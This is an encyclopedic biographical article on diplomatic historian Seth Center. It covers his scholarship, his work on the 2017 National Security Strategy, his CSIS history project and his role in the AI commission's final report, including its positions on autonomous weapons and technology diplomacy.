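# Seth Center: historian, national security staffer and State Department AI envoy

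## Career in outline and training as a historian

Seth Center is an American diplomatic historian who became a State Department official working on artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. He helped write the 2017 National Security Strategy, which set out the first Trump administration's priorities abroad. He later led the writing of the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI commission), a 15-member body set up by Congress, which published the report in March 2021. In January 2023 he took charge of a new State Department office for critical and emerging technologies, the US government's term for fields it considers important to national security, such as AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and quantum technology. Before these jobs, he completed a doctorate on the Vietnam years and worked for a time as a government historian,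 writing about past policy for officials who were making new policy.

### Posts and dates

Most of the public record of this career consists of biographies that employers issued, and they are much better on titles than on dates. The posts run roughly as follows:

- Historian at the State Department's Office of the Historian: there by December 2013; the biographies give no dates.
- Historian on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, the White House staff that advises the president on foreign and defense policy: from fall 2016.
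- Director for National Security Strategy and History on the NSC staff: 2017–2019.
- Senior fellow and director of the Project on History and Strategy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank: after the NSC; no dates.
- Senior advisor to the AI commission: no dates.
- Member of the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's in-house strategy office: no dates.
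- Senior advisor at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private body that carried on the AI commission's work: after CSIS; no dates.
- Deputy special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department: from January 2023.
- Acting special envoy: later; no date.

The NSC dates come from CSIS's undated notice of Center's arrival there. *US State Department looks to bolster tech diplomacy* (2023), a news report in The National on 3 January, is the source for the deputy post, and the State Department's announcement, republished by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, confirms the appointment. The later biography, from Center's time as acting special envoy, has no dates. Constellation Research's *Seth Center* and Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center* print it in nearly identical words, so they count as one source. It lists Policy Planning first, then the AI commission, then the NSC. The order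 appears to be reverse chronological, which would put the Policy Planning job after the commission, but this is a guess from the layout.

Employers who publish staff biographies also have good reason to get a title right but little reason to mention how many other people worked on a document, so a phrase like "led the writing" is weak evidence unless another source supports it.

Center probably joined the Office of the Historian between June 2012 and December 2013, judging by the minutes of the committee of outside scholars that advises it. The staff list in the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation June 4–5, 2012* (2012) does not include him, but the list in the minutes for 9 December 2013 does. These may be attendance lists, in which case his absence from the first proves little. The minutes for 19–20 June 2017 still place him with the Office,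 at a time when CSIS places him at the NSC. Departments often lend staff to the NSC while keeping them as employees, which would explain the overlap, but neither source mentions a loan.

### Cornell, Virginia and the fear of decline

Center took a BA in history and government at Cornell and a PhD in diplomatic history at the University of Virginia. In a History News Network interview, *We Can Always Learn More History*, he credited Michael Kammen, Walter LaFeber and Sherman Cochran at Cornell with leading him to graduate school. His adviser at Virginia was Melvyn Leffler, a historian of the Cold War. His other teachers there included Brian Balogh and Philip Zelikow, a historian who had run the work behind the 9/11 Commission's report as its executive director.

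Center's dissertation, *Confronting Decline* (2011), examines how the fear of national decline affected American ideas about the country's role in the world from 1968 to 1975. Center traces that fear to the prospect of defeat in Vietnam, the Soviet Union's rough equality with the United States in nuclear forces, and many Americans' loss of faith in the "American Way of Life."

One response was new thinking that Center calls "transformationalist". Its adherents rejected power politics, the view that states should mainly pursue power and balance it against one another. They paid more attention to transnational issues, which cross borders and do not fit neatly into dealings between governments. Some wanted the United States to pull back from its commitments abroad, which Center calls neoisolationism. These ideas gained some respectability among intellectuals and the public, and they affected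 the image the country projected to others.

The same fear also produced a backlash, and the dissertation's main claim is that this backlash left the older ideas stronger than before. In domestic politics, the "silent majority" (President Nixon's name for the Americans who were not out protesting) did not want to give up the myths tied to national identity. The new thinkers took evidence of American decline as a reason to change course, but military and civilian officials in the government drew almost the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that a decline in American power would make the world more dangerous, and that it would therefore be unwise to experiment with giving up power politics.

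Center grants that people at the time noticed the new ideas more than the continuity, and that the new ideas anticipated the world after the Cold War. But he judges the survival of inherited ideas to be the most important feature of the period. This judgment about proportion is hard to settle because intellectuals who change their minds publish essays about it, while those who quietly keep their views leave less evidence, even if they are the majority. His claim about officials is easier to test because officials write memoranda.

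In 2010, a year before the dissertation, Center published a chapter on a related subject, the United Nations' Department of Public Information. The library catalogue of the Austrian Academy of Sciences lists the chapter in Osgood and Etheridge's *The United States and public diplomacy*, under the main title "Supranational public diplomacy". Public diplomacy normally means a government's efforts to inform and influence people in other countries, but Center extended the term to an international organization.

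The editors outline the argument in their introduction, which Wordtrade's *The United States and Public Diplomacy* reprints in part. Historians had mostly written about how the superpowers manipulated the early UN, but Center looked at the newly independent countries, which had almost no money for their own publicity but had votes in the General Assembly. Working through the Non-Aligned Movement (states outside both Cold War blocs) and the Group of 77 (a coalition of developing countries), they turned the UN's information department into an outlet for a message against colonialism, apartheid and racism.

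William Rugh, a retired ambassador with a long career in public diplomacy, gave Center's chapter a lukewarm assessment in his review of *The United States and Public Diplomacy* (2010). By Rugh's summary, the UN department claimed to deal in "facts not propaganda" but glossed over the organization's failures and avoided blaming any member state. In its early years it kept quiet about colonialism; by the 1970s it was taking the Third World's side, including in the campaign against Western dominance of the news media. Rugh complained that Center did not bring the story up to date, a criticism he made of most of the book. This is a practitioner's complaint and slightly unfair to a historical study. A better question is whether the publicity worked. The editors call it effective, yet in the same introduction they criticize their field for assuming that such campaigns have the impact their sponsors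 intended.

### The Office of the Historian

At the State Department, Center worked in an office with two different products. The better known is *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS), the official documentary record of American foreign policy, which had some 500 volumes by 2014. The office's historians select documents from across the government, annotate them, and seek declassification from every agency with a stake in them. A 1991 statute requires the record to be "thorough, accurate and reliable". The office aims to publish within 30 years of the events but usually misses that target. Of the seven volumes it expected to publish in 2013, five came at what its general editor called the 33-year line.

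The other product is the policy study, a historical analysis for people inside the government. A 2016 profile in the Foreign Service Journal, apparently written by Tracy Whittington, a member of the Office's own staff, put the number of studies at more than 2,500. They concentrate on the last three decades, which FRUS has not yet reached. Some are written at a bureau's request, such as a paper on the American departure from Somalia in 1990. Others prepare a new ambassador for a post or follow a sudden event; one historian wrote about Mali after the coup there. Authors draw on archives, interviews and memoirs, and the Office eventually sends the studies to the National Archives. Douglas Frantz, then assistant secretary of state for public affairs, called the Office a "SWAT History team" at the committee's meeting of 8–9 December 2014.

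Iran shows how much the two kinds of work differ. Shortly after American talks with Iran began in 2013, Frantz asked for background, and the policy historians delivered a detailed paper in two hours. They could do so because they had finished a project on Iran in 2011, on their own initiative, expecting that someone would ask. The FRUS volume on Iran for 1951 to 1954, by contrast, was the end of a 40-year effort. According to the minutes for 6–7 June 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry was still holding it back because he thought the timing was wrong. It came out the following year, under a new secretary. A documentary volume has to satisfy the declassifiers and, on a sensitive subject, the diplomats, while a policy study has to reach one official before a decision. Few outsiders ever see a policy study, so an error in it may go unnoticed for years.

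According to CSIS, Center's subjects there were the Iraq War, post-conflict and stabilization operations (restoring order and government after fighting), strategic communications and public diplomacy, and how the United States organizes its diplomacy. In December 2013 his colleague William McAllister told the advisory committee that the Iraq work would help the compilers of FRUS, and another colleague, Chris Morrison, said it had already brought new documents into the Office. Such early collecting is valuable because papers go missing and memories fade, and at its usual pace FRUS will not reach the 2003 invasion until the 2030s.

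### Four claims about public diplomacy

Center's *The Evolution of American Public Diplomacy* (2013), a short paper dated 2 December 2013, gives a closer view of Center's work for the department. On that day the US Advisory Commission on Public Diplomacy, a presidentially appointed panel that appraises US public diplomacy, held an open meeting at the Capitol on the state of the field, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Advisory Commission On Public Diplomacy; Notice of Meeting* (2013). The notice does not name Center, but the paper was very likely for that meeting. The available text is a 2017 blog repost that credits the commission's page on the State Department site. It has no footnotes, so readers have to take its evidence largely on trust.

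Center argues that American public diplomacy during the Cold War came to be seen as a success, even a golden age, only after the Soviet empire collapsed. He cites congressional hearings from the late 1980s, when nobody knew that victory was close. Members and witnesses complained that no one could measure the programs' effects, that budgets were short, and that public diplomacy stood apart from policymaking. Congress also asked whether ambassadors cared about it and whether terrorism was keeping officers from going out to meet people. The US Information Agency (USIA), which ran most of these programs, rarely had a say in policy. Edward R. Murrow, its most famous director, complained that people expected it at the crash landing without having invited it to the take-off. This evidence shows that practitioners in the 1980s felt much like their successors, but it does not quite show that their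 programs worked no better, since successful agencies also complain about money.

The government merged USIA into the State Department in 1999, and Center argues that public diplomacy there was still in its adolescence 14 years later. The merger meant creating a new career track in the Foreign Service and rebuilding capacity that budget cuts had destroyed after the Cold War. It also meant changing a department whose diplomats were used to working behind closed doors and avoiding risk. Planners at the time of the merger proposed that each regional bureau have a deputy assistant secretary for public diplomacy, but the department took more than a decade to create those posts. Habits presumably take longer to change. Center, who worked for the department he was assessing, concludes that progress was halting but real, and easy to miss amid daily crises.

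Center is more critical of attempts to coordinate information work across the government. Officials had tried to join civilian and military efforts well before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they tried again afterward under the name "War of Ideas". Early in the George W. Bush administration, the White House set overall policy while an under secretary handled the State Department's share. Bush then moved the lead to the State Department, and in 2009 it returned to the White House. Meanwhile, the military greatly expanded its own communications work, and civilians worried that it was taking over. Working groups analyzed the problem, drafted strategies and disappeared. Each set of leaders thought it had built something effective, but its successors found weak structures and no strategy. Center counts the Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications as a success, but it was small,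 had backing from senior policymakers and bypassed existing structures, so it offers little support for another large reorganization. The pattern resembles the one in his dissertation, where contemporaries announced a new start but older habits survived.

The paper ends with the more hopeful claim that public and traditional diplomacy were converging. Center argues that threats and opportunities increasingly came from inside societies, so diplomats could no longer deal only with governments in capital cities. Colin Powell, as secretary of state, moved posts and money to new areas and saw that satellite television could constrain even authoritarian governments. Condoleezza Rice spoke of "Transformational Diplomacy" and Hillary Clinton of "Smart Power". In the Arab Spring countries from 2011, public diplomacy officers spent as much effort helping to build local capacity as explaining American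 policy.

This is the weakest part of the paper. Apart from Powell's reallocation and the work in the Arab countries, the evidence is mostly secretaries' slogans, which Center had just given the reader reason to distrust. This part is also in tension with the claim about adolescence, although both can be true if diplomats' work was changing faster than the department that employed them. Center's deeper reason for expecting convergence is that the goal of public diplomacy is inseparable from the American aim of defending the free flow of goods, ideas and people. He treats that aim as a permanent part of US policy, and his argument depends on it remaining so.

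## The 2017 National Security Strategy and the history project at CSIS

Center's first task on the NSC staff, according to CSIS, was to document how the Obama administration's main national security initiatives had developed. Like part of his State Department job, this was work for the historical record. In February 2017, a month into the Trump administration, H.R. McMaster became national security adviser. He was an army general who had written a history of how Vietnam became an American war, and he wanted to use old documents in current work.

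The best source on what this meant in practice is CSIS's *Online Book Event*, an October 2020 conversation between McMaster and Center about McMaster's book *Battlegrounds*. McMaster recalled asking Center for the papers behind big policy shifts under earlier presidents. They looked at NSC 68, the 1950 plan for containing the Soviet Union, and at George H.W. Bush's post-Cold War memoranda. McMaster said he also used Center's ideas about how to structure the NSC's process.

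### The strategy and its authors

A National Security Strategy is a public document in which a president sets out how the administration sees the world and what it plans to do about it. Congress has required one since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. It has no budget attached, and its use inside the government is indirect. Nadia Schadlow, who led the writing of the 2017 strategy, gave the example of the border wall in Statecraft's *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made*. A secretary of homeland security could cite the text as proof that the president wanted the wall, and then argue about funding.

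Many national security strategies have had little planning behind them. *U.S. National Security Strategy Lessons Learned* (2021) likens the public strategies since the Cold War to an extended speechwriting exercise. The Trump administration, by contrast, followed its public strategy with classified directives on particular regions and topics. It was also the first new administration to publish a strategy in its first year.

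Schadlow held about 12 significant meetings with officials from the State, Defense, Treasury and Commerce departments and other agencies. She asked them for papers of two or three pages, and sometimes sent drafts as PDFs so that they would object to the substance instead of inserting words like "robust". Schadlow told CBS News (2018) that the president had a "huge imprint" on the document. *Giving the New National Security Strategy the Attention It Deserves*, a commentary from Center's later employer, CSIS, describes him as reviewing and altering it in some depth.

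The result, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), describes China and Russia as "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to change the international order in their favor. The administration said China wanted to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific and spread its state-driven economic model, while Russia wanted spheres of influence near its borders. It blamed American complacency after the Cold War, arguing that policy had assumed for two decades that trade and membership in international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners, and that this had mostly proved false. It added that the two countries' intentions were "not necessarily fixed" and that it would cooperate with them, from a position of strength, where interests overlapped.

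The 55-page strategy covers AI only briefly. AI comes last in a list of eight emerging technologies that the administration promised to prioritize, with a remark that the field was moving fast, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons". Later in the document, the administration warned that rivals would combine personal and commercial data with AI-based analysis, and accused China of using AI to rate its citizens' loyalty. The strategy gives much more space to the National Security Innovation Base, the administration's name for the network of universities, national laboratories and companies that turns ideas into products. To protect it, the White House proposed tighter screening of foreign investment and possible visa restrictions on science students from certain countries. It also wanted faster hiring of technical staff and closer partnerships with companies.

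Experts disagreed about how new the strategy was. In a *Policy Roundtable* introduced by Inboden (2017), Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson called the language on China an evolutionary change. The Bush administration had already written of hedging against China in its 2006 strategy, and the Obama administration had promised in 2015 to manage competition with it "from a position of strength". Zack Cooper and Mira Rapp-Hooper saw something closer to a break, because the new strategy no longer rested on the hope that engagement would make China a "responsible stakeholder". Center took the second view at the 2020 event, where he called the turn on China one of the quickest shifts on so large an issue without a clear conflict to cause it. He had worked on the document, so he was hardly a neutral judge, and his view contrasts with his dissertation, which had stressed how well old ideas survive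 announcements of new ones.

CSIS says Center "helped conceptualize and write" the strategy. McMaster said he did "tremendous work" on it, but McMaster was a guest at Center's own event and was likely to be generous. Inboden, a University of Texas scholar who was not Center's employer, is a better source. In the week the strategy came out, he singled out Schadlow and Center among McMaster's staff for developing and drafting it and getting it through the departments. Center was therefore probably one of the main drafters under Schadlow. However, no source ties him to a particular passage, and Schadlow does not mention him in her Statecraft interview, though she names few colleagues there.

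Readers cannot tell from the strategy's style who wrote which lines. "A central continuity in history is the contest for power" could come straight from Center's dissertation, but McMaster is a historian too, and in 2020 he told much the same story of complacency after the Cold War.

### Analogies and origins

Center moved to CSIS in 2019 to direct the Project on History and Strategy. The project's premise was that officials in a hurry rely on phrases like "a new Marshall Plan", while historians who know better write too slowly to help. CSIS's *Project on History and Strategy* describes the remedy as a "marketplace" in which historians would fit their research to Washington's pace and have it ready before anyone needed it.

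This is applied history, the use of the past to inform present decisions. Center explained his version to History News Network, distinguishing analogy, which compares a current event with a similar past one, from research into a situation's origins. An analogy can help an official see what is familiar about a problem and what is new. Research into origins can explain how a diplomatic relationship developed or why a rival behaves as it does. It can also recover the reasons for an old decision, so that officials can check whether those reasons still hold. Center thought governments badly needed this because people change jobs so often that history there "can be as recent as yesterday".

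Center thought the biggest obstacle was time. A historian has to reach the reader before the decision is made, as the State Department's historians did with their two-hour paper on Iran. Another obstacle is that officials tend to think their problem has no precedent, especially when the obvious precedent ended in disaster. But Center believed that "we confront very few truly novel challenges". That belief favors his own profession, and he offered no count to support it.

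He was more cautious about the most popular analogy at the time, between the Cold War and US-China relations. He asked whether anyone should use the comparison if the differences outweigh the similarities. He left the question open, since history has no formula for weighing them, and said his project was meant to make the comparison more precise. In December 2019 he introduced a public discussion at CSIS, *China, the United States, and the Cold War*, with his old adviser Melvyn Leffler on the panel. The organizers asked whether people used the analogy merely because it was familiar, and how much damage it was doing. Such doubts were common among specialists. Most contributors to Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable* on a new cold war rejected the comparison at first sight.

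### Five cases in "Tech-Politik"

The fullest example of Center's method is CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, a 2019 policy brief that he wrote with Emma Bates, a research associate on the project. That fall the project had held private roundtables with five historians: Emily Gibson, Michael Gordin, William Hitchcock, Ian Johnson and Margaret O'Mara. The brief covers five cases that roughly match the historians' specialties, so much of the research is presumably theirs. Center and Bates chose the questions and drew the lessons for policy.

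Center and Bates warn at the start that no analogy perfectly captures the technological competition between the United States and China. They add, following Gordin, that a poor match can still be useful because it highlights what is distinctive about the present. This is reasonable, but a contrast shows only where the past is no guide, and they also want positive lessons. Only some of their cases support such lessons.

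The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of civilian basic research, had a slow start. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, wrote a study for President Roosevelt proposing continued federal support for science. Congress then took five years to create the foundation, in 1950, because members disagreed about patents, the geographic spread of grants, the place of social science and who would control it. In 1952 the NSF had $3.5 million, while the Defense Department was spending about $1 billion on research, 90 percent of the federal total. Some powerful members of Congress also feared a "federal takeover" of local education. By Center and Bates's account, the foundation won them over with a detailed 1955 study of how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training. Congress then gave it $40 million and raised its education budget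 eightfold.

Center and Bates describe the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 as a political crisis. Americans often remember it instead as a shock that woke the country up, and in 2019 people in Washington were wishing for another one. Both countries had announced plans for a satellite, and the United States could have launched one a year earlier if President Eisenhower had made it a priority. He had put the money into missiles, where the United States was ahead. But he was facing a recession, a health crisis and the fallout from sending troops to integrate a school in Little Rock, and his opponents could blame the Soviet "win" on his thrift. Eisenhower complained that one had only to say "moon" or "missile" and "everyone went berserk". The famous results of Sputnik, such as the National Defense Education Act of 1958, came largely from plans that officials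 and legislators had already drafted.

The lesson is to have proposals and institutions ready before the political moment comes. It applies even if China is nothing like the Soviet Union, because it depends only on Congress working roughly as it did in the 1950s, which seems a modest assumption. It also corrects a story that people were using in a debate then under way. These two cases are the most convincing part of the brief, and they are closer to the study of origins than to analogy.

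The argument about Silicon Valley also starts with a myth, that of entrepreneurs in garages who did without the government. Lockheed, a defense contractor, was the valley's largest employer from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. The space program needed light, powerful transistors, which local firms specialized in, and the government bought computing technology long before it made commercial sense. Even the original Google search engine came out of graduate work with federal grants. Center and Bates stress that this money reached the valley through Stanford and many subcontractors, with no central manager. Other policies helped, including tax breaks for small firms, California's ban on non-compete clauses and the 1965 immigration law. Immigrants later led more than half of the companies founded there between 1995 and 2005. (The 2017 strategy, with its possible limits on foreign science students,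 had put more weight on the risks of openness, though it too acknowledged the need to recruit talent.)

They conclude from this that "throwing money at the problem" is underrated, provided that the government supplies funds, customers and rules that favor competition and then lets others choose the research. This is a plausible reading of one great success, but money alone cannot explain it, because by their own account Washington funded several such "startup towns" and only one became Silicon Valley. They also say that the investment has paid for itself many times over, but give no estimate. They concede that federal money, especially defense money, now matters much less to innovation than it did, and that nearly all the best data scientists work for private firms. A dollar of public funding may therefore have less influence over the direction of technology today, even if it still produces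 good science.

Center and Bates use the Soviet Union to test the opposite model. They acknowledge that by 1991 it had the world's largest scientific community and perhaps half of the world's engineers, and that it excelled at mathematics, geology and huge projects such as rockets. Its planners could also back unpopular research for years. But when they were wrong, nobody could easily correct them. In 1948 they banned genetic research, so the country missed much of the benefit of molecular biology and hybrid crops.

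The failure in computing is more instructive. In the 1950s Soviet researchers led in some areas, such as machine translation. Later, fearing that they were falling behind, the authorities decided to copy IBM's 360 computer and moved the whole sector from broad research to replication. (Center and Bates date this decision to the early 1960s, but IBM did not announce the machine until 1964.) The planners assumed that computers would improve at the same steady pace as earlier technologies, so that a copy would remain useful. Computers improved much faster, and the decision crippled the Soviet industry.

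The Soviet Union's failures may have come from poverty rather than centralization. Center and Bates point out that it had to make concentrated bets because it could not afford to fund many lines of research at once, as China can. They also note that China has a dynamic economy, that its researchers and companies have deep ties with American ones, and that by some measures it has been the United States' largest scientific partner for decades. They admit that a rich centralized state could make huge mistakes and still achieve "equally huge successes". This concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge, because the Soviet case supports decentralization as a good way to avoid large errors but gives little reason to expect that China will lose the competition because of its errors.

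The last case is German-Soviet cooperation between the world wars. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from rebuilding its forces, so the German army secretly developed and produced weapons on Soviet soil. The Soviets got technology, capital and training in return. 255 German firms took part, and as many as 55 percent of Soviet tanks depended on German parts. Within 15 years, the Soviet Union went from producing no aircraft to supplying the world's largest air force. Britain and France controlled their own exports but did nothing about trade between the two outcast states. Cooperation stopped when Hitler came to power, then partly resumed after the two governments signed their pact in 1939.

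Center and Bates draw two lessons from German-Soviet cooperation. Shutting several states out of the international order can push them together despite their ideologies, and governments may go on helping a future adversary for "far longer than seems rational". They compare the German-Soviet bargain to the American arming of Afghan fighters who later became a threat, and they apply the second lesson to democracies that accept Chinese investment despite the political influence that comes with it. They are predicting what other governments will do, not recommending cooperation with China. The analogy is weak because Germany and the Soviet Union cooperated largely as outsiders with a common grievance, while the democracies were insiders doing business with a member of the World Trade Organization. One case is enough to show that ideology does not reliably prevent such deals, but it cannot show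 how long they will last.

The warning about exclusion also complicates the 2017 National Security Strategy's claim that including rivals in international institutions did not make them benign. Both claims can be true, in which case including rivals and excluding them are both risky.

Center and Bates are more moderate on spending than their talk of a technological contest suggests. They think the Soviet system would have collapsed regardless of American science, and that Eisenhower's worry about the cost of a crash program might have looked wise if the 1958 recession had lasted. They favor funding research and education because both strengthen the economy, whether or not they help win the contest.

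### "After Disruption"

The following year the project turned from technology to world order. *After Disruption* (2020), edited by Center and Bates, collects essays by seven historians on how order returns after pandemics, wars and revolutions. Among them, Alexander Bick writes on the Peace of Westphalia, Glenda Sluga on the Concert of Europe, Daniel Sargent on the 1970s and Hillary Briffa on the role of small states. CSIS's list of the project's publications credits the whole report to Center and Bates, but they only commissioned and edited it, and the arguments in the essays are the historians' own.

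## The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

"Tech-Politik" argued that governments should have proposals ready before the political moment comes. Center also worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), whose job was to produce such proposals for AI. Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the law required it to recommend ways to advance AI for national security and defense, and to consider foreign competition, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

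The commissioners started in spring 2019 and published interim reports and quarterly memos because they thought AI was moving too fast to wait for the final report. Congress had adopted some of their recommendations before that report came out. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* gives its length as 756 pages. The report includes draft laws and executive orders that officials could use directly.

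### Who wrote it and who approved it

NSCAI's *Staff List* names two senior advisors, Center and Robert Nelson, along with 29 people under research and analysis and dozens of outside contributors, including Nadia Schadlow, Center's superior on the 2017 strategy. It does not show who worked on which chapters. Center was still hosting events for CSIS in October 2020, five months before the report appeared, so he either joined the commission late or held both jobs at once.

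The claim that Center led the writing comes from his official biography, which OpenSanctions, a database of public officials, traces to the State Department's website. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked the full-time staff as a group and named no lead writer. The claim therefore rests on one employer's account, though it is plausible, since a text with this many contributors needs someone to pull it together and Center had recently helped draft a national strategy.

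The commissioners decided what the report would recommend. They released NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) for public comment in January and voted to approve the final version at a public meeting on 1 March, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. The government's technical reports library lists the final version under the commissioners' names, as Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), *Final Report*.

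### The case for spending

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* opens with the claim that "no comfortable historical reference" captures AI's impact on national security. The commissioners rejected comparisons with the stealth bomber, the moon race and electricity, but then quoted Thomas Edison on electricity. The opening is odd because the report's lead writer was a historian who thought truly novel challenges were rare.

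The commissioners cited historical precedents for their proposals. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work compared the White House technology council they wanted with the National Security Council, and their spending plans with Eisenhower's interstate highways. The commission also proposed a second National Defense Education Act and wrote, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race with China*, that fear after Sputnik had motivated the first. That is close to the popular story that Center and Bates had tried to correct in 2019. The similarity suggests that Center did not control every line of the report, or that he accepted a useful simplification.

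The argument itself is simple. AI gives an advantage in almost any field, civilian or military, and China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends continued. The US government was neither organizing nor investing to prevent this. The main proposals were:

- Research: double federal non-defense spending on AI research every year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and give more researchers access to computing power and data.
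- Chips: spend perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, and stay at least two generations ahead of China.
- Defense and intelligence: make the military and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025.
- People: found a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve of technologists, and make it easier for skilled immigrants to stay.
- White House: set up a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president.

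Schmidt and Work also proposed $40 billion to expand federal AI research and widen access to it, which they called a modest down payment. They did not say what period it covered. The figure is hard to reconcile with the annual target of $32 billion. Doubling spending each year to reach that target implies $16 billion the year before, so those two years alone would total $48 billion. They expected the federal government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years, including on digital infrastructure.

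For the Defense Department, being AI-ready meant having shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understood the technology, faster purchasing and new ideas about how to fight. The commission thought the shortage of technical staff was the biggest obstacle. Schmidt and Work justified the hurry by citing Henry Kissinger's dilemma that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. This is a good reason to start early, but not a basis for deciding how much to spend.

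### Testing, weapons and talks with rivals

The commission presented unreliable AI largely as an obstacle to adoption. It warned that if systems failed in unpredictable and harmful ways, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. To build "justified confidence" in AI, it therefore called for research on AI security and on how people and machines work together, more testing at the Defense Department, and senior officials responsible for AI in each agency. The report also addressed some dangers outside the military contest. In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) and other groups concerned with AI safety had urged the commission to deal with pandemics in its main work, and the final report called for making biosecurity a top-tier priority.

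NSCAI's chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, is more detailed. The commissioners judged that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if they were properly designed and tested and a human authorized their use. Once someone had authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could carry out the rest by itself. A weapon that stayed in a city for a long time might need fresh approval more often than one under the sea, where there are fewer people and conditions are more predictable.

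The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that states had not agreed on a definition after years of UN talks, and that nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which no military was likely to allow. It also argued that Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey the law. Verification is the hardest of these objections to answer, and the commission proposed research on it, such as on tamper-proof records that inspectors could check.

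The commission wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and it wanted similar statements from Russia and China. It admitted that no one could verify these either, but argued that they could still help, because a government that trusts its rivals not to automate a launch has less reason to automate its own. This is in some tension with the point about empty promises. The best defense of the argument is that every nuclear power has a strong interest of its own in avoiding an accidental launch. But the commissioners conceded in a note that some leaders might trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order, and a pledge would do little about that.

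The commission also wanted the United States to talk to its rivals about AI in a crisis. The country already had a security dialogue with Russia, and the commission proposed an equivalent with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. It suggested rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "tripwires" that would stop automated escalation until a human stepped in. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) added a second channel, led by the State Department, for cooperation and complaints on civilian technology. The commissioners wanted to keep the two channels separate so that a quarrel over trade or data would not interrupt talks about avoiding war.

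Some of these ideas came from outside the commission, though Center may have written them up. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes a November 2020 meeting at which arms control experts urged commission representatives to support human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with Russia and China. All three proposals entered the report in some form.

### A technology lead for the State Department

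The commission made recommendations for the State Department, where Center later ran an office. Its *Second Quarter Recommendations*, a July 2020 memo, called for a council of senior officials on technology, technology officers at embassies, and AI training for diplomats, including new ambassadors. It also backed the department's existing proposal for a bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technology. That bureau would report to the under secretary for arms control, according to *Cyber Diplomacy*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO.

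The final report's diagnosis was broader. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* describes a State Department with no clear lead on emerging technology, so allies did not know which senior official to call about AI or quantum computing. By June 2021 the department was reviewing its arrangements. In *A State Department for the Digital Age*, Saeed (2021), a former senior diplomat, argued that arms control specialists would neglect the economic and political side of technology. Saeed wanted a new under secretary in charge of all technology issues and cited the commission as recommending the same.

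The department adopted only part of this. It opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022, which Congress then wrote into law, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. It opened the envoy's office in January 2023. FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech* reported that Center would answer to the deputy secretary through the ambassador who headed the cyber bureau. Allies now had a contact for technology issues, and the department no longer treated technology as a branch of arms control. But the commission had wanted one senior official in charge, and the department had created two units. The envoy's office also had to coordinate with other bureaus that kept their own technology work.

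Even this arrangement did not last. CSC 2.0 (2025), the successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity, complained that a restructuring had scattered the department's cyber experts and taken resources from the bureau. In March 2026 the department announced a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which covers cyberattacks, space security and the misuse of AI (Security Today, *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, 2026). With its focus on adversaries, the new bureau is closer to the security bureau of the July 2020 memo than to the broader post Saeed wanted.

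### The race with China and other criticisms

Most published criticism concerned the framing of AI as a race with China. Klare saw a "distinct Cold War character" in the draft, with AI in place of ballistic missiles. The Nation predicted that the recommendations would turn universities into outposts of the Pentagon, drive out Chinese scholars and take money from medicine and climate work.

Some of these predictions go well beyond what the commission proposed. It wanted stricter visa vetting to limit "problematic research collaborations", but also wanted to attract more foreign talent. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission warned against cutting all research and commercial ties with China. Its proposed dialogue on civilian technology included climate change and public health.

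The commission's own text supports a more serious objection. In the weapons chapter, the commissioners warned that competition could push states to field untested systems and leave less time for human oversight. Yet Schmidt and Work wrote that "we should embrace the AI competition" because it would speed up innovation. The commission answered that the United States had rigorous testing procedures and could talk to its rivals about the danger. That answer depends on American procedures holding up under the same pressure, but the commissioners worried mainly about whether Russian and Chinese procedures would.

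Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* faults the commission for giving too little attention to civilians. The person who uses an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, so the weapon's behavior is hard to predict. The commission had already argued that better target recognition could save lives, citing a study in which misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents in Afghanistan where US forces caused civilian casualties. This is a strong argument for more accurate weapons, but a weapon that is accurate on average can still do something its user did not expect.

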